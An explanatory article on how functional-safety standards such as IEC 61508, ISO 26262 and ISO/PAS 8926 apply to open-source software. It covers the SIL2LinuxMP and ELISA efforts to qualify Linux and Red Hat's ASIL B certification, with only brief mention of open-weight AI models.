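# Open collaborative development and safety assurance for powerful AI

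## What safety assurance requires and why open development strains it

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning equipment, such as a railway signal that shows green when it should show red, or an infusion pump that delivers the wrong dose. Its general international standard for electronic and programmable systems is IEC 61508. Several industries have derived their own versions, including carmakers, who use ISO 26262. Both standards suit companies that write software to a plan, keep records during development and take responsibility for the result. Much of the software now going into such equipment comes from open-source projects, which let anyone read, change and reuse their code and are often not run by a company. Anyone who wants to use that code in a safety function has to assemble the evidence afterwards and find someone to sign off on it.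 The same difficulty arises with AI models that many parties build together, or that a company releases for anyone to download.

### From a brake warning to an assurance case

When a sensor detects a fault in a car's brakes, a message travels over the car's network, and software in the instrument cluster draws a red warning symbol on the dashboard. If the symbol fails to appear, the driver may carry on with failing brakes. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) starts from the ISO 26262 definition of safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". Under this definition, the carmaker must prove that the remaining risk is low enough, but need not prove that the symbol can never fail.

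*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes how engineers move from general safety goals to specific requirements. They analyse the hazards and set a safety goal for each, such as ensuring that the driver learns of a brake fault. They refine the goal into a functional requirement, such as showing the warning within half a second, then into technical requirements for particular components, and finally into separate hardware and software requirements.

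How rigorously they must do all this depends on the integrity level, a grade based on the risk the function has to control. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 26262 has four automotive ones, ASIL A to ASIL D, with the most demanding last. In a car, the grade reflects how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could still control it. The grade therefore applies to a function in a particular use. The chipmaker Analog Devices gives the example of a braking system that may have a lower ASIL in an agricultural vehicle than in a car. If the brake warning is rated ASIL B, any software that could suppress the warning symbol, including the operating system, must also meet ASIL B unless the engineers can show that it cannot interfere.

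The result of this work is an assurance case, which engineers in these industries usually call a safety case. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) defines it as the argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence satisfies them. For the dashboard, the claim might be that the cluster warns the driver of every brake fault, to ASIL B. The argument would be that the requirements cover every fault message, the software meets the requirements, and an independent monitor lights a separate lamp if the screen freezes. The evidence would be test results, analyses and review records, each tied to the step it supports. A gap in the argument or the evidence weakens the claim, and even a thousand passing tests do little to support it if the argument omits the possibility that the screen freezes.

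The company that builds the cluster into a car is the integrator, and it is responsible for the safety of the whole. An assessor judges whether the work meets the standard. According to the 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), assessors must be more independent of the developer at higher integrity levels. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. At the levels between, the choice depends on factors such as the novelty and complexity of the design. A large firm may use an organisation of its own if the management and resources are separate, but many firms use an outside certifier such as exida or one of the TÜV companies. According to exida's *Qualification and Certification of Open Source Software*, certifiers have largely stopped publishing their full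 assessment reports, so readers of a certificate often learn little about the reasoning behind it.

### Open licence, open weights, many hands

Open-source licences let anyone read, change and redistribute a program's source code, but they don't determine who writes it. For example, L4Re, a hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems side by side on one machine), is open source but has belonged to a single vendor, Kernkonzept. Ahmann (2026), an open-source manager at the automotive supplier ETAS, notes in the survey *Open Source for Safety-Critical Systems* that single ownership makes certification easier but leaves fewer companies to share the cost.

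In collaborative development, contributors with many different employers, or none, propose changes, and a smaller group of committers decides which to merge. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Such a model can come from one company, as OpenAI's gpt-oss models did, or from a broad research collaboration, as the language model BLOOM did. Collaborative development and open weights create different problems for safety assurance, and a project can have either problem without the other. Joint authorship makes it hard to say who is responsible for a system, while evidence about a model that anyone can modify is hard to match to a particular version.

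### What the standards expect of a developer

The table below shows, item by item, how safety assurance requirements conflict with collaborative development. The middle column summarises what the 61508 Association tells assessors to look for, and the right-hand column describes a typical well-run open project with no safety programme of its own.

| Expectation | What the assessor looks for | What an open project usually has |
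|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | A reviewed and approved specification, precise enough to test | Code, user documentation and sometimes an outside specification; rarely a statement of what the software must do for safety |
| Traceability | A link from each safety requirement to design, code and test, and back again | Links from each change to its discussion; tests of what the code does, with no requirement behind them |
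| Controlled change | A recorded request, an impact analysis, an authorisation, and the ability to rebuild any earlier version | A complete history, review before merging and automatic tests, but no analysis of what a change does to safety |
| Competent staff | Named people in named roles, with evidence of their competence | Committers with a public record of work; contributors whom no integrator has trained or can direct |
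| A party that signs | A legal person that stands behind the claim | Usually nobody |

Controlled change is the assurance requirement that open projects meet best. In *Linux for Safety Critical Systems in IEC 61508 Context*, written in the late 2000s, Mc Guire argued that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, already worked with a rigour "quite hard to find in industrial projects". He was then safety coordinator of OSADL, an association for open source in industrial automation. His evidence included subsystem maintainers, staged release candidates and a public suite of roughly 3,000 tests. He conceded that Linux had no single specification and offered its aim of conforming to POSIX, a published standard for Unix-like systems, as a partial substitute. But POSIX describes how an operating system should behave towards programs in general, and an assessor of the brake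 warning would still want to know what the kernel must do when the drawing task misses its deadline.

Mc Guire thought a safety project was at least as likely to fail because the integrator's own staff did not understand open source as because of trouble with standards and regulators. He complained that some companies built on open code but forbade their employees to join the project's mailing lists. The same company can also face the problem that concerns Ahmann, which is that an integrator has less influence over maintainers than over a paid supplier and cannot easily train or direct them.

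Somebody can close most of these gaps by writing the missing requirements, linking them to tests and analysing the changes, even years after the code was written. But that work does not provide anyone to sign for the software. Linux comes from a community "without a manufacturer that may be held liable", according to *How to make Linux safe in a standards-compliant manner*, a paper from the automotive software supplier Elektrobit. An integrator can take on the liability, but it then faces the difficulty that *Fitting Automotive Quality and Safety Expectations to Free and Open Source Software* (2024) describes. The car industry normally keeps residual risk down by assessing the engineering process, and in this case that process took place outside the integrator's organisation.

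### Ways in for existing software

None of this shuts open source out. The standards have long had to deal with pre-existing software, meaning old in-house code and commercial products as well as open source, and IEC 61508-3, the part on software, offers three routes for it. Route 1S is for software whose developers followed the standard from the start. Route 2S is proven in use, an argument from operating history. Route 3S is an assessment of software whose development did not comply. (These are the routes of the 2010 edition. National committees voted on the draft of a third, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), in the spring of 2025.)

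Route 3S sounds like a concession and is closer to doing the work late. On the 61508 Association's account, the applicant has to

- specify what the software must do in its new application, as rigorously as for any other safety element of that grade;
- produce a design specification precise enough to check against those requirements;
- test the software systematically, and review all parts of the code;
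- show that functions the system does not need cannot disturb it, by removing them, disabling them, walling them off or testing for interference;
- identify every credible way the software can fail, and provide a defence;
- fix the configuration, the hardware and the tools that build the code.

Zephyr is an open-source operating system for small devices. The project's *Zephyr Safety Overview* calls Route 3S "basically the route 1s with existing sources". For SIL 3, the project expects its tests to exercise every entry point, statement and branch of the code in scope, with a written justification for anything they cannot reach. The amount of code therefore matters a great deal. An example in IEC 61508 uses a commercial kernel of 30,000 lines. Mc Guire estimated that the full Linux source is roughly 100 times larger, though any one device runs a much smaller part of it.

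An applicant can also combine routes, using operating history for an old release, Route 3S for the changes since then, and Route 1S for all later work. In every case, the software needs a safety manual that lists its exact configuration, known faults, mandatory constraints and the residual risks that pass to the integrator. If no evidence supports the manual's claims, nobody may use the software in a safety-related system.

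In the car industry, the older route for approving pre-existing software is clause 12 of ISO 26262-8, which covers the qualification of software components. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) interprets the clause as allowing outside libraries, including open-source ones, if their developers followed the necessary safety standards. The same paper observes that software for automated vehicles relies heavily on open-source tools and libraries whose developers did not follow those standards. Ahmann recommends the clause for less complex software. According to *Qualification of Complex Pre-existing Software for Safety-critical Automotive Systems*, re-engineering an entire large component often took less effort than qualifying it.

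That paper was part of the groundwork for ISO/PAS 8926, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements*, which ISO published in January 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full standard, and Ahmann expects its content to move into the third edition of ISO 26262. The integrator first classifies a specific version and configuration of the software by provenance and complexity. Provenance is P1 if there is evidence that the developers followed a recognised standard, P2 if their process had gaps that the integrator can accept or compensate for, and P3 otherwise. Complexity is C1 if no chosen measure, such as the number of lines of code or branching paths, is high, C2 if some are but the integrator judges the risk acceptable or manageable, and C3 otherwise.

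| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| C2 | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| C3 | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

Clause 12 covers Class I software. Class II software needs further safety activities, which the integrator must define and justify. Both classes require an impact analysis covering the ASIL of the requirements assigned to the software, its interfaces, timing and configuration data, and the quality of its existing documents. Class II software then needs a suitability evaluation. If too little design information is available, the integrator must reconstruct the architecture and divide the software into sub-elements it can examine.

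For the dashboard, a small drawing library from a project with no process records would be P3 and C1, which makes it Class II. An operating-system kernel from the same sort of project could fall in the one cell that ISO does not recommend, or outside it if the integrator argues that the process gaps are tolerable. The classification depends heavily on how the words "acceptable" and "manageable" are interpreted, so two carmakers could classify the same kernel differently and both follow the document, as long as each records its reasons.

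The remaining option is the safety element out of context, a component that its supplier develops to ISO 26262 before knowing which car will contain it. The supplier assumes how the component will be used and writes down these assumptions of use, which might include, for instance, that the cluster has a hardware timer that restarts the processor if the software hangs. The assumptions bind the system integrator. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, written for the company's chips, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil all of them. If a particular car lacks such a timer, the supplier's safety claim does not hold there, however good the component is.

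The arrangement suits open projects in one respect, since a project can publish its assumptions without knowing its users. The difficulty is the requirement to develop to ISO 26262. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) considered Jailhouse, an open-source hypervisor, as a possible safety element out of context and found no public documents on how its developers had planned or designed it, so someone would have had to compile them from scratch.

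### Proven in use and its arithmetic

Years of trouble-free running look like the natural evidence for a popular open-source program. How much running would a safety claim need? Suppose dangerous failures arrive at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below some limit, one needs enough hours that software sitting exactly at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them without a failure:

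e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The upper limit of the SIL 2 band for functions in continuous operation is one failure per million hours, which makes T about 3 million hours. A thousand units running day and night accumulate that in 3,000 hours, or 125 days. A single failure during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The upper limit of SIL 3 is ten times stricter and requires 30 million hours without a failure.

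A large fleet can reach such totals, but only hours in operation count. Cars stand still most of the time, so at an hour's driving a day the thousand units would need more than eight years. Failures must also be reported. If owners report one failure in ten, 3 million hours without a report support a limit no tighter than one failure per hundred thousand hours. The 61508 Association therefore wants auditable records of how many copies are running, a defensible estimate of their duty cycle and a fault database corrected for under-reporting. An open project can seldom record how many copies are running, because anyone may copy it without telling anybody.

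The hours must also come from a single version. Changing one line can introduce a fault that earlier running could not have revealed, so the count restarts with each release unless someone can justify, with numbers, treating several releases as one. Frequent fixes are good for security, but they keep resetting this count. If a project issues a fix every month, each unit runs a given version for about 730 hours, so collecting 3 million hours before the next fix would take about 4,100 identical units running continuously.

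Finally, the earlier use has to match the new one. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a technical specification on reused software, allows proven-in-use claims for SIL 1 and SIL 2 only. The hardware must be identical, and the inputs, sequences and timings of the intended use must have occurred before with the same relative frequency. Even then, according to the specification, hidden internal states can make software behave differently on the same inputs. Popular software almost inevitably fails this test, because it runs in many versions and configurations on many machines, for purposes largely unrelated to braking. Phones running the same kernel never trigger the brake warning, and cars with sound brakes don't trigger it either.

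Ahmann writes that, for Linux, proven in use under ISO 26262 "is not about popularity or maturity" and requires evidence for the same item in a comparable safety context. Mc Guire, who wanted Linux in safety systems, had already abandoned operating history as sufficient evidence, even for SIL 1. Certifiers have since become more willing to consider other kinds of evidence. exida (2026) accepts that the classical development model often conflicts with open-source practice, and offers a path to certification up to SIL 2 or ASIL B that gives weight to how each project actually works.

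## SIL2LinuxMP and ELISA: companies pool the work of qualifying Linux

Much of a Route 3S assessment of the Linux kernel is the same regardless of who does it. The kernel has one development process, and an argument about that process is as useful to a robot maker as to a carmaker, so two groups of companies have tried to share the cost. OSADL, the industrial association where Mc Guire was safety coordinator, announced SIL2LinuxMP in 2012 and wound it down in 2018. The project aimed for certificates but missed its target date for them. In 2019 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), which does not aim for certificates.

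### The 2002 study

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, had already paid for an early assessment of Linux, with support from the defence ministry and the civil aviation regulator. In *Preliminary assessment of Linux for safety related systems*, Pierce (2002) judged version 2.4 of the kernel by whether engineers knew its behaviour precisely enough, whether that behaviour suited the application, and whether failures were rare enough. Pierce concluded that Linux would broadly suit SIL 1 and SIL 2, might suit SIL 3 with more evidence, and could not meet SIL 4.

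The reliability evidence was weaker than that verdict suggests. Experience at Pierce's firm suggested 30,000 to 50,000 hours between failures, while SIL 1 requires 100,000. To support a higher figure, Pierce used a model whose only inputs are the number of remaining faults and the operating time so far. With 100 faults and 20,000 users over one year (about 175 million hours if the machines ran continuously), the model predicted well over a million hours between failures, which is in the SIL 2 range. Pierce called the calculation "very approximate" and considered the inputs conservative. But it counts hours on office desktops and web servers, which fail the test of comparable use.

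Pierce also estimated that a certification project would take six to eight person-years, or four to five engineers for up to two years. The team would write a single specification of what Linux does, merge the existing test suites and trace every test to the specification, measure how much of the code the tests reach, and inspect by hand the code that looked complex or broke the usual rules for safe C. Later releases would take less work because the team would analyse only what had changed. Pierce wanted all the material published free of charge.

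### Who paid, and for what

OSADL had run a working group on safety-critical Linux since 2007. Its members wanted to use multi-core processors, which many specialised safety operating systems did not support, and to avoid depending on a single vendor. Engineers who knew Linux were also easier to find. *OSADL SIL2LinuxMP successfully kicked off* (Mc Guire, 2012) announced a project for mobile machinery, robotics and injection moulding, with TÜV Rheinland as the assessor and completion planned for mid-2014.

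The partners intended to certify the lowest layers of a Linux system to SIL 2 on an ordinary industrial computer board. These layers were the boot loader, the kernel, the basic file system, and the part of the C library through which programs call the kernel. The plan excluded applications, except for a few utilities for inspecting the system and running tests.

OSADL's *Letter of Intent* (2014) set the budget at 320,000 euros. Four full partners would pay up to 64,000 each, four reviewing partners 8,000 each, and OSADL the remaining 32,000. Half the money would stay in a blocked account until the certifier confirmed in writing that the method could be expected to succeed. If an engineer costs about 100,000 euros a year, the budget would pay for roughly three person-years, so the plan depended heavily on staff lent by the partners.

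The same letter provided for general methods and arguments to go into a public package under an open licence, while material about one partner's hardware and requirements would stay private unless that partner agreed to release it. Only full partners could use a TÜV Rheinland certificate, each for its own reference platform. The companies were therefore pooling the general argument, but each would still have been responsible for its own system.

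### "Compliant non-compliant development"

This was OSADL's name for Route 3S. On its project page, OSADL's *SIL2LinuxMP*, the association ruled out both alternatives, compliance from the start and proven in use. The strategy that Mc Guire presented over the following years went roughly like this:

1. Take a particular use, analyse its hazards, and work out what each safety function needs from the operating system.
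2. Select a kernel version, a configuration and a set of features, and leave out everything the system does not need.
3. Go through the standard's objectives and look for what kernel developers do to the same end, such as naming a maintainer for each subsystem or checking every patch against a submission list.
4. Show from the records that the developers really work this way.
5. Where the evidence falls short, add tests and analysis on the chosen hardware.
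6. Write down the constraints that anyone using the result must respect.

SIL2LinuxMP relies heavily on selection. In *Discussion of Statistical Methods for SIL2LinuxMP*, Mc Guire (2016) conceded that IEC 61508 "was not really conceived with selection as primary strategy in mind", but thought the standard robust enough to allow it. He reported that TÜV Rheinland was reviewing the adjusted process and that it looked feasible.

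The fourth step turned out to be a research problem. *Analyzing the Software Development Life-Cycle using Data-Mining Techniques*, the abstract of a 2017 FOSDEM talk, calls it one of the project's major challenges, and the team built a framework to mine the metadata of kernel commits. But much of the evidence of review is in email. Developers discuss patches on more than 200 mailing lists, and the link between a discussion and the final commit is lost when a maintainer merges the patch. *The List is the Process* (2019) presents a tool that restores the link by looking for similar patches, so an assessor can follow a change from its first draft to the repository.

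The rule that every patch must first appear on a public list also has exceptions. The kernel takes in more than 10,000 patches per release cycle of about two and a half months. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) describes a search for patches that seemed to have bypassed public discussion, which was meant to spot security fixes that developers had prepared in secret. Secrecy may be sensible for a security hole, but it leaves an assessor with no public evidence that the patch was reviewed.

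In the fifth step, Mc Guire put analysis ahead of testing. IEC 61508 always pairs the two, but Mc Guire argued in *Kernel DLC Metrics, Statistic Analysis and Bug-Patterns* that traditional testing is relatively ineffective on a system this complex. The tools for judging kernel tests were also immature. Many safety standards call for modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding measure of whether the tests have shown that each condition in a branch can change the outcome by itself. According to Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Linux Fly* (2024), the two main open-source compilers had only recently gained support for it, 22 years after Pierce had noted that nobody knew how much kernel code the public tests reached.

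### What the bug statistics could show

Mc Guire's 2016 slides describe the project's attempt to measure the kernel's quality using the stable series, the numbered updates that maintainers issue after each main release. These updates should contain only bug fixes, so the number of fixes in each one gives some indication of the bugs in the original release. Many fixes also carry a tag naming the commit that introduced the bug, which gives the bug's age. For the 4.4 series, about 36% of fixes had the tag. The team checked whether tagged fixes were representative of all fixes and found that, across 14 updates, the number of tagged fixes explained about three quarters of the variation in the total.

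If the process is sound, fixes should become rarer as a series ages. The team first fitted a straight line to the 3.10 series, and it predicted no fixes at all around update 170 and a negative number after that. Mc Guire discarded the line and used a Poisson model, in which the expected number of fixes in update *n* is

e^(a + bn)

A negative *b* means that the number of fixes per update falls over time. For the 3.10 series, *a* was 4.38 and *b* was −0.0085, so the expected number fell from about 80 fixes per update to about 34 after a hundred updates. Mc Guire tabulated eight series. Fixes per update declined significantly in five of them, showed no significant trend in two, and rose in one, version 3.2, from about 68 to about 110.

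These trends are less certain than the tiny p-values suggest. Under a Poisson model, most counts with a mean of 122 should fall within about 20 of that mean. The 14 updates in the 4.4 series ranged from 51 to 343, far more scatter than the series' downward trend can explain. A falling count can also mean that fewer people are looking for bugs. Mc Guire similarly described the update number as a stand-in for everything the community does over time, including testing and introducing new bugs.

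The team then asked how many of these bugs would have affected a real system. The 4.4 series had received 1,643 fixes by update 13. Nearly half were in device drivers, but a minimal configuration for an Intel i7 processor used only 1.4% of the driver code. Mc Guire adjusted for the share of code used in each part of the kernel and estimated that about 9% of the fixes, or some 145 bugs, would have affected that configuration. This estimate is the best quantitative case for selection, since leaving code out removed about nine bugs in ten.

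The automatic method could not judge severity, so somebody had to read each of the 145 bugs to find out how many were dangerous. The team had analysed 25 and found one that was potentially safety-related. Mc Guire said that 25 was too few for an estimate. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the dangerous share would run from 0.1% to 20%, or from none to about 30 of the 145 bugs.

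A bug count also does not translate into a failure rate, because a software fault does nothing until the right conditions trigger it, and then it does the same thing every time. The team had not yet studied those conditions. It had a method for estimating the number of undiscovered bugs, which used the history to count how many bugs found later were already present at a given date, but Mc Guire called the mathematics "not yet sound".

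Across the series, the number of fixes tracked the number of files changed almost one for one, so a typical fix stayed within about one file. This did help the process argument, because engineers can assess the impact of a local fix much more easily than that of one that spreads through the kernel. A local bug can still be just as dangerous as one that spans many files.

*Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (The Shape of Code, 2025) describes a dataset of 90,760 fixes across 63 kernel versions, about 55 times as many fixes as Mc Guire had for the 4.4 series. That much data can make the trends and age estimates more precise, but someone still has to decide which bugs could hurt people.

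### Verifying a kernel that nobody specified

The main objection to qualifying Linux is that the kernel lacks a specification, so tests can't show whether its behavior is correct. LDRA, which sells verification tools, makes a blunt version of this objection in *Linux and critical applications like oil and water*. It sees no evidence that Linux typically meets objectives such as traceability, and argues that a compliant application cannot make up for an operating system without such evidence.

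Pierce had found much the same. The manual pages were imprecise, POSIX covered the calls a program can make but left out much else, and the effect of a call could depend on all the calls programs had made to the kernel before it. Pierce proposed writing the specification afterwards, to capture the existing system's intended behaviour, and letting the maintainers rule on anything that looked like a defect. This is workable, but a specification drawn from the code will tend to inherit the code's mistakes, and the maintainers' rulings are the only check on this.

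OSADL's first response was to use an existing specification. Mc Guire (2014), in *OSADL SIL2LinuxMP*, proposed a subset of POSIX as the requirements, with a public POSIX test suite and long-term measurements from OSADL's own test farm as the evidence. He thought Linux at ASIL B was "doable" and did not regard it as high-risk. Testing against POSIX can at least show where the kernel fails to meet the requirements, but it doesn't fill the gaps that Pierce had found in POSIX.

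The reply had changed by the time of *Past and Future* (Bulwahn, McGuire and Stewart, 2018), which used the example of a robot that can hurt someone only by leaving a marked area. If only the steering program can make it leave, the engineers need to understand the kernel only as far as steering depends on it. They should then rely only on properties of Linux for which good evidence already exists. This seems to be a correct reading of Route 3S, which ties the specification to the new application.

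Kernel code shares one privileged memory space, so a fault in one part can interfere with another. Pierce had warned that a driver could corrupt a program's memory and that an application cannot defend itself against a failing operating system without help from hardware. An engineer who has specified the ten kernel functions that steering needs must therefore still show that the rest of the kernel does not interfere with them. Mc Guire's team first counted calls between parts of the kernel. In the minimal i7 configuration, the processor-specific code called 117 functions in the kernel's core and 50 in memory management. The team hoped to turn such counts into a measure of how failures spread, but had not done so by 2016. emlix's *Making it possible to build safe and secure systems with Linux* describes a rival design that avoids the problem by not relying on the kernel for safety.

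The objection therefore leaves open whether Linux can be assessed, but it defeats any claim that rests on a few well-specified functions without covering the rest of the kernel. SIL2LinuxMP had not finished that remaining work.

### How SIL2LinuxMP ended

The project finally started on 1 April 2015, with four full partners and eight reviewing partners. Its full partners over the years included BMW Car IT, Intel, the robot maker KUKA, A&R Tech and Sensor-Technik Wiedemann. A review in March 2016 found the first year's results promising enough to continue the project.

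By December 2016 the partners had not supplied the hardware platforms or descriptions of use needed for the second year, and their staff were contributing less time than planned. OSADL's *SIL2.2 Letter of Intent* (2017) extended the work by nine months and added paid staff. Partners pledged only 196,000 of the 312,000 euros required, and one unnamed partner covered the remaining 116,000. OSADL's *SIL2.3 Letter of Intent* (2017) records that the goal of at least two certificates by 31 March 2017 "could not be reached". In October 2017 suitable hardware and its safety documentation were still missing, and OSADL made 2018 a year of dissemination and training.

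SIL2LinuxMP almost certainly ended without a certificate. In 2018, Bulwahn and colleagues listed its results as some first technical investigations and a compliance route that a safety authority had reviewed. When ELISA began, OSADL's general manager credited SIL2LinuxMP with "some groundwork".

Bulwahn and colleagues drew mostly organisational lessons. The partners had set the project up as research and never established open collaboration on safety, a field the three authors called "difficult & mind-bending". The partners also lacked shared hardware and documentation. Members who took little part struggled to use the results, which suggests that much of the value was in what people had learned and could not simply hand over as documents. Bulwahn and colleagues most wanted to keep the three-day workshops, of which the project had held eight. They still thought that assessing a stable kernel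 "seems doable - but not trivial".

Bulwahn, by then at Elektrobit, returned to the subject in a seminar looking back over eight years. ELISA's announcement of the seminar, *Certifying Linux* (2024), reports more experts and more commercial attention since 2018, and calls using Linux in safety-related systems "still a challenging activity to pursue".

### ELISA

ELISA's founding members were Arm, BMW Car IT, KUKA, Linutronix and Toyota (Olin, 2019, *The Linux Foundation Launches ELISA Project Enabling Linux In Safety-Critical Systems*). BMW Car IT, KUKA and Linutronix had belonged to SIL2LinuxMP. Kate Stewart of the Linux Foundation said that earlier attempts had "lacked the critical mass" to establish a widely accepted method. ELISA moved the work to a neutral organisation with settled governance, as the 2018 retrospective, which Stewart co-wrote, had advised.

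ELISA's charter sets the goal of developing shared elements, processes and tools for Linux-based systems that others will submit for certification. Member companies pay annual fees under a published agreement (ELISA, 2020), but the mailing lists, meetings and code are open to anyone. SIL2LinuxMP gave its members a deadline and the prospect of a certificate. ELISA has neither, so it cannot fail in the same way, but its progress is harder to judge.

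In early 2026 ELISA's working groups covered safety architecture, open-source engineering process, Linux features, tools, whole systems, and particular industries such as cars and aircraft. ELISA (2026) names group leaders from Codethink, ETAS, Red Hat, NVIDIA and Boeing. Ahmann (2026), in *ELISA Project Overview*, lists the main joint achievements of 2025: new members, a session at the Linux Plumbers Conference, a safety summit, two workshops, three online seminars, an index of technical documents and a chat server. The list includes no finished safety argument, although the project was in its seventh year. The groups also do technical work, including BASIL, a tool that addresses the weakness in traceability that LDRA and Pierce both identified. Several groups were looking for new leaders, and the medical devices group had no slot in the February 2026 progress reports.

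Ahmann, who chairs ELISA's technical steering committee, listed the collaboration's limits early in the same presentation, on a slide headed "STOP - Limitations!". The collaboration cannot engineer a user's system to be safe or ensure that the user knows how to apply its methods. It also "cannot relieve you from your responsibilities, legal obligations and liabilities". Bulwahn and colleagues gave the same list in 2018.

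Another limit on the list is that ELISA cannot create a separate Linux kernel for safety uses. This follows from the argument inherited from SIL2LinuxMP, which bases the case for Linux on evidence from a large community that keeps reviewing and repairing the mainline kernel. A private safety version would drift away from that process. Users therefore have to keep up with a kernel that changes by thousands of patches every cycle, and somebody has to pay for assessing the changes. In a comparison of open-source safety projects, Ahmann (2025) listed integrators as the source of certification money for ELISA, with Red Hat and Codethink as examples.

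## Red Hat, Elektrobit and Codethink: a company takes responsibility for Linux

ELISA leaves certification to the companies that use its methods, and three companies have made their own safety claims. Red Hat, an American company that sells supported versions of Linux, sought a certificate for the operating system itself. Elektrobit and the embedded-Linux firm emlix built a system that monitors Linux from outside and does not rely on it. Codethink, a British software consultancy, asked an assessor to judge its method of developing software.

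The companies' claims differ more than their announcements suggest. In *Code, Compliance, and Confusion*, Ahmann (2026) complained that "nobody clearly defines/limits the words being used by marketing", and advised engineers to read certificates carefully and check which part of a system performs the safety function.

| Date | Assessor | What the assessor judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | TÜV Nord | A minimum viable product of Elektrobit's supervised Linux | Positive assessment for SIL 2 and ASIL B |
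| June 2024 | exida | The maths library in Red Hat's system | ASIL B certificate |
| November 2024 | TÜV SÜD | The base of Elektrobit's hypervisor | ASIL B certificate |
| January 2025 | exida | Red Hat's way of running safety and other programs on one kernel | Concept certificate |
| May 2025 | exida | Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System, first on one Renesas chip | ASIL B certificate |
| November 2025 | exida | Codethink's development method | Positive assessment against SIL 3 expectations |

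### Red Hat: certifying the operating system

Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System is a version of Red Hat's server Linux adapted for cars. The company announced it in 2021 and set out to make it the first continuously certified Linux for vehicles, meaning that its certification would stay current as the software was updated.

Red Hat began with the maths library, which computes functions such as sines and logarithms. This was an easy place to start because the sine of a number has one right answer, which an engineer can specify and test, and which hardly depends on what other programs have done before. The kernel can't be specified and tested so simply, and its behaviour does depend on what other programs have done. Red Hat presented the library's certificate as "tangible proof" that its approach to a safe Linux worked, although the harder work on the kernel was still to come.

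The next step was mixed criticality, which means running programs with an ASIL and programs without one on the same kernel. ISO 26262 labels programs without an ASIL QM, for quality management, because ordinary quality control is enough for them. exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025) described the result as functional safety certification. A few months later exida's Jonathan Moore called it a "concept certificate", and Red Hat's *Pioneering efficient automotive mixed-criticality software design* (2025) gives its scope as selected requirements from two parts of ISO 26262, those on the concept phase and software.

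The May 2025 certificate covers the operating system as a safety element out of context, within limits that Red Hat sets out in its product description. It covers the kernel's memory management, scheduling, file systems, networking, timers and the drivers that come with the kernel source. It also covers a few services outside the kernel, the tool that runs containers, and part of the C library. A car's software image can contain other packages, but safety programs may call only the certified functions, and a compiler plug-in helps enforce this. The certificate covers much more than the minimal configuration SIL2LinuxMP had studied.

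According to CentOS's *Continuous certification for safety-critical applications*, written while the assessment was still under way, the open-source process behind the system does not comply with any current safety standard, and Red Hat supplements it with its own activities. The company used the software part of ISO 26262 as a framework and followed ISO/PAS 8926, which does not recommend using complex software developed through a process with serious gaps. Red Hat in effect argued that its extra work made the gaps tolerable, even for a kernel of this size, and exida agreed.

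Red Hat could also have its own developers trained in safety, which is hard to arrange with outside contributors. Moore reported that many of the company's kernel maintainers and senior developers had passed exida's Functional Safety Practitioner qualification.

Red Hat says that it developed and validated its approach "in collaboration with exida", so the assessor helped to shape the interpretation of ISO 26262 that it then used to judge the product. This is not improper in itself, since applicants and assessors often agree on an interpretation early. Moore was also unusually warm for an assessor, and predicted that "a few vested interests" would keep opposing open source in safety applications. A carmaker whose own assessor reads the standard more strictly may have to argue some of the same points again.

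### Freedom from interference

Freedom from interference means that a fault in one part of a system cannot spread to another part and break a safety requirement there. On a dashboard, a fault in the map must not stop the brake warning. The map could interfere with the warning program by overwriting its memory (spatial interference), by taking so much processor time that the warning comes late (temporal interference), or by using up a resource both need, such as free memory (resource interference).

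Carmakers have often dealt with this by giving each program its own virtual machine. Red Hat instead keeps a single kernel and puts all the QM programs in a container, which it says starts faster and needs less memory. Two kernel features enforce the separation. Namespaces limit which resources are visible to programs in the container, so they cannot see or open a device that the integrator has not assigned to it. Control groups cap the processor time and memory that the container can use.

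Red Hat and the automotive software company Vector designed a demonstration of this. A program that generates heavy load slows a simulated driver-assistance application when both run in the safety partition, but not when the load-generating program runs inside the container. The demonstration covers a program that uses too many resources, which is an easier case than one that causes the kernel itself to malfunction.

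That harder case remains, because the container and the safety programs share the kernel. Red Hat qualifies the kernel code that safety programs use, or that keeps the partitions apart, to ASIL B. It removes code that the system does not need, and analyses and tests what remains to show that it does not interfere. The tests follow the three kinds of interference:

- For spatial interference, Red Hat fuzzes every system call open to the QM programs, which means bombarding it with odd or malformed inputs. The test kernel includes a tool that reports invalid memory accesses.
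- For temporal interference, it measures delays in safety programs while a public suite of kernel tests puts the QM side under stress.
- For resource interference, it checks under the same sort of stress that the safety programs keep what the integrator allocated to them.

Red Hat also injects faults to see whether the kernel's built-in protections catch them. As a last safeguard, it requires a watchdog, a separate hardware timer rated ASIL B.

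This is a serious answer to the objection that defeated simpler arguments for Linux, but part of it resembles a statistical argument. Fuzzing finds bugs but cannot show that none are left, so much depends on when Red Hat decides it has fuzzed enough. The company describes its pass criteria only as "predefined". The watchdog helps with some failures more than others. In the common design that Ahmann describes, the computer must keep answering challenges, and a frozen kernel soon misses one, but a kernel that corrupts the warning program's data could go on answering correctly. Red Hat's case against that failure rests mainly on the qualified code, the built-in protections and the fuzzing.

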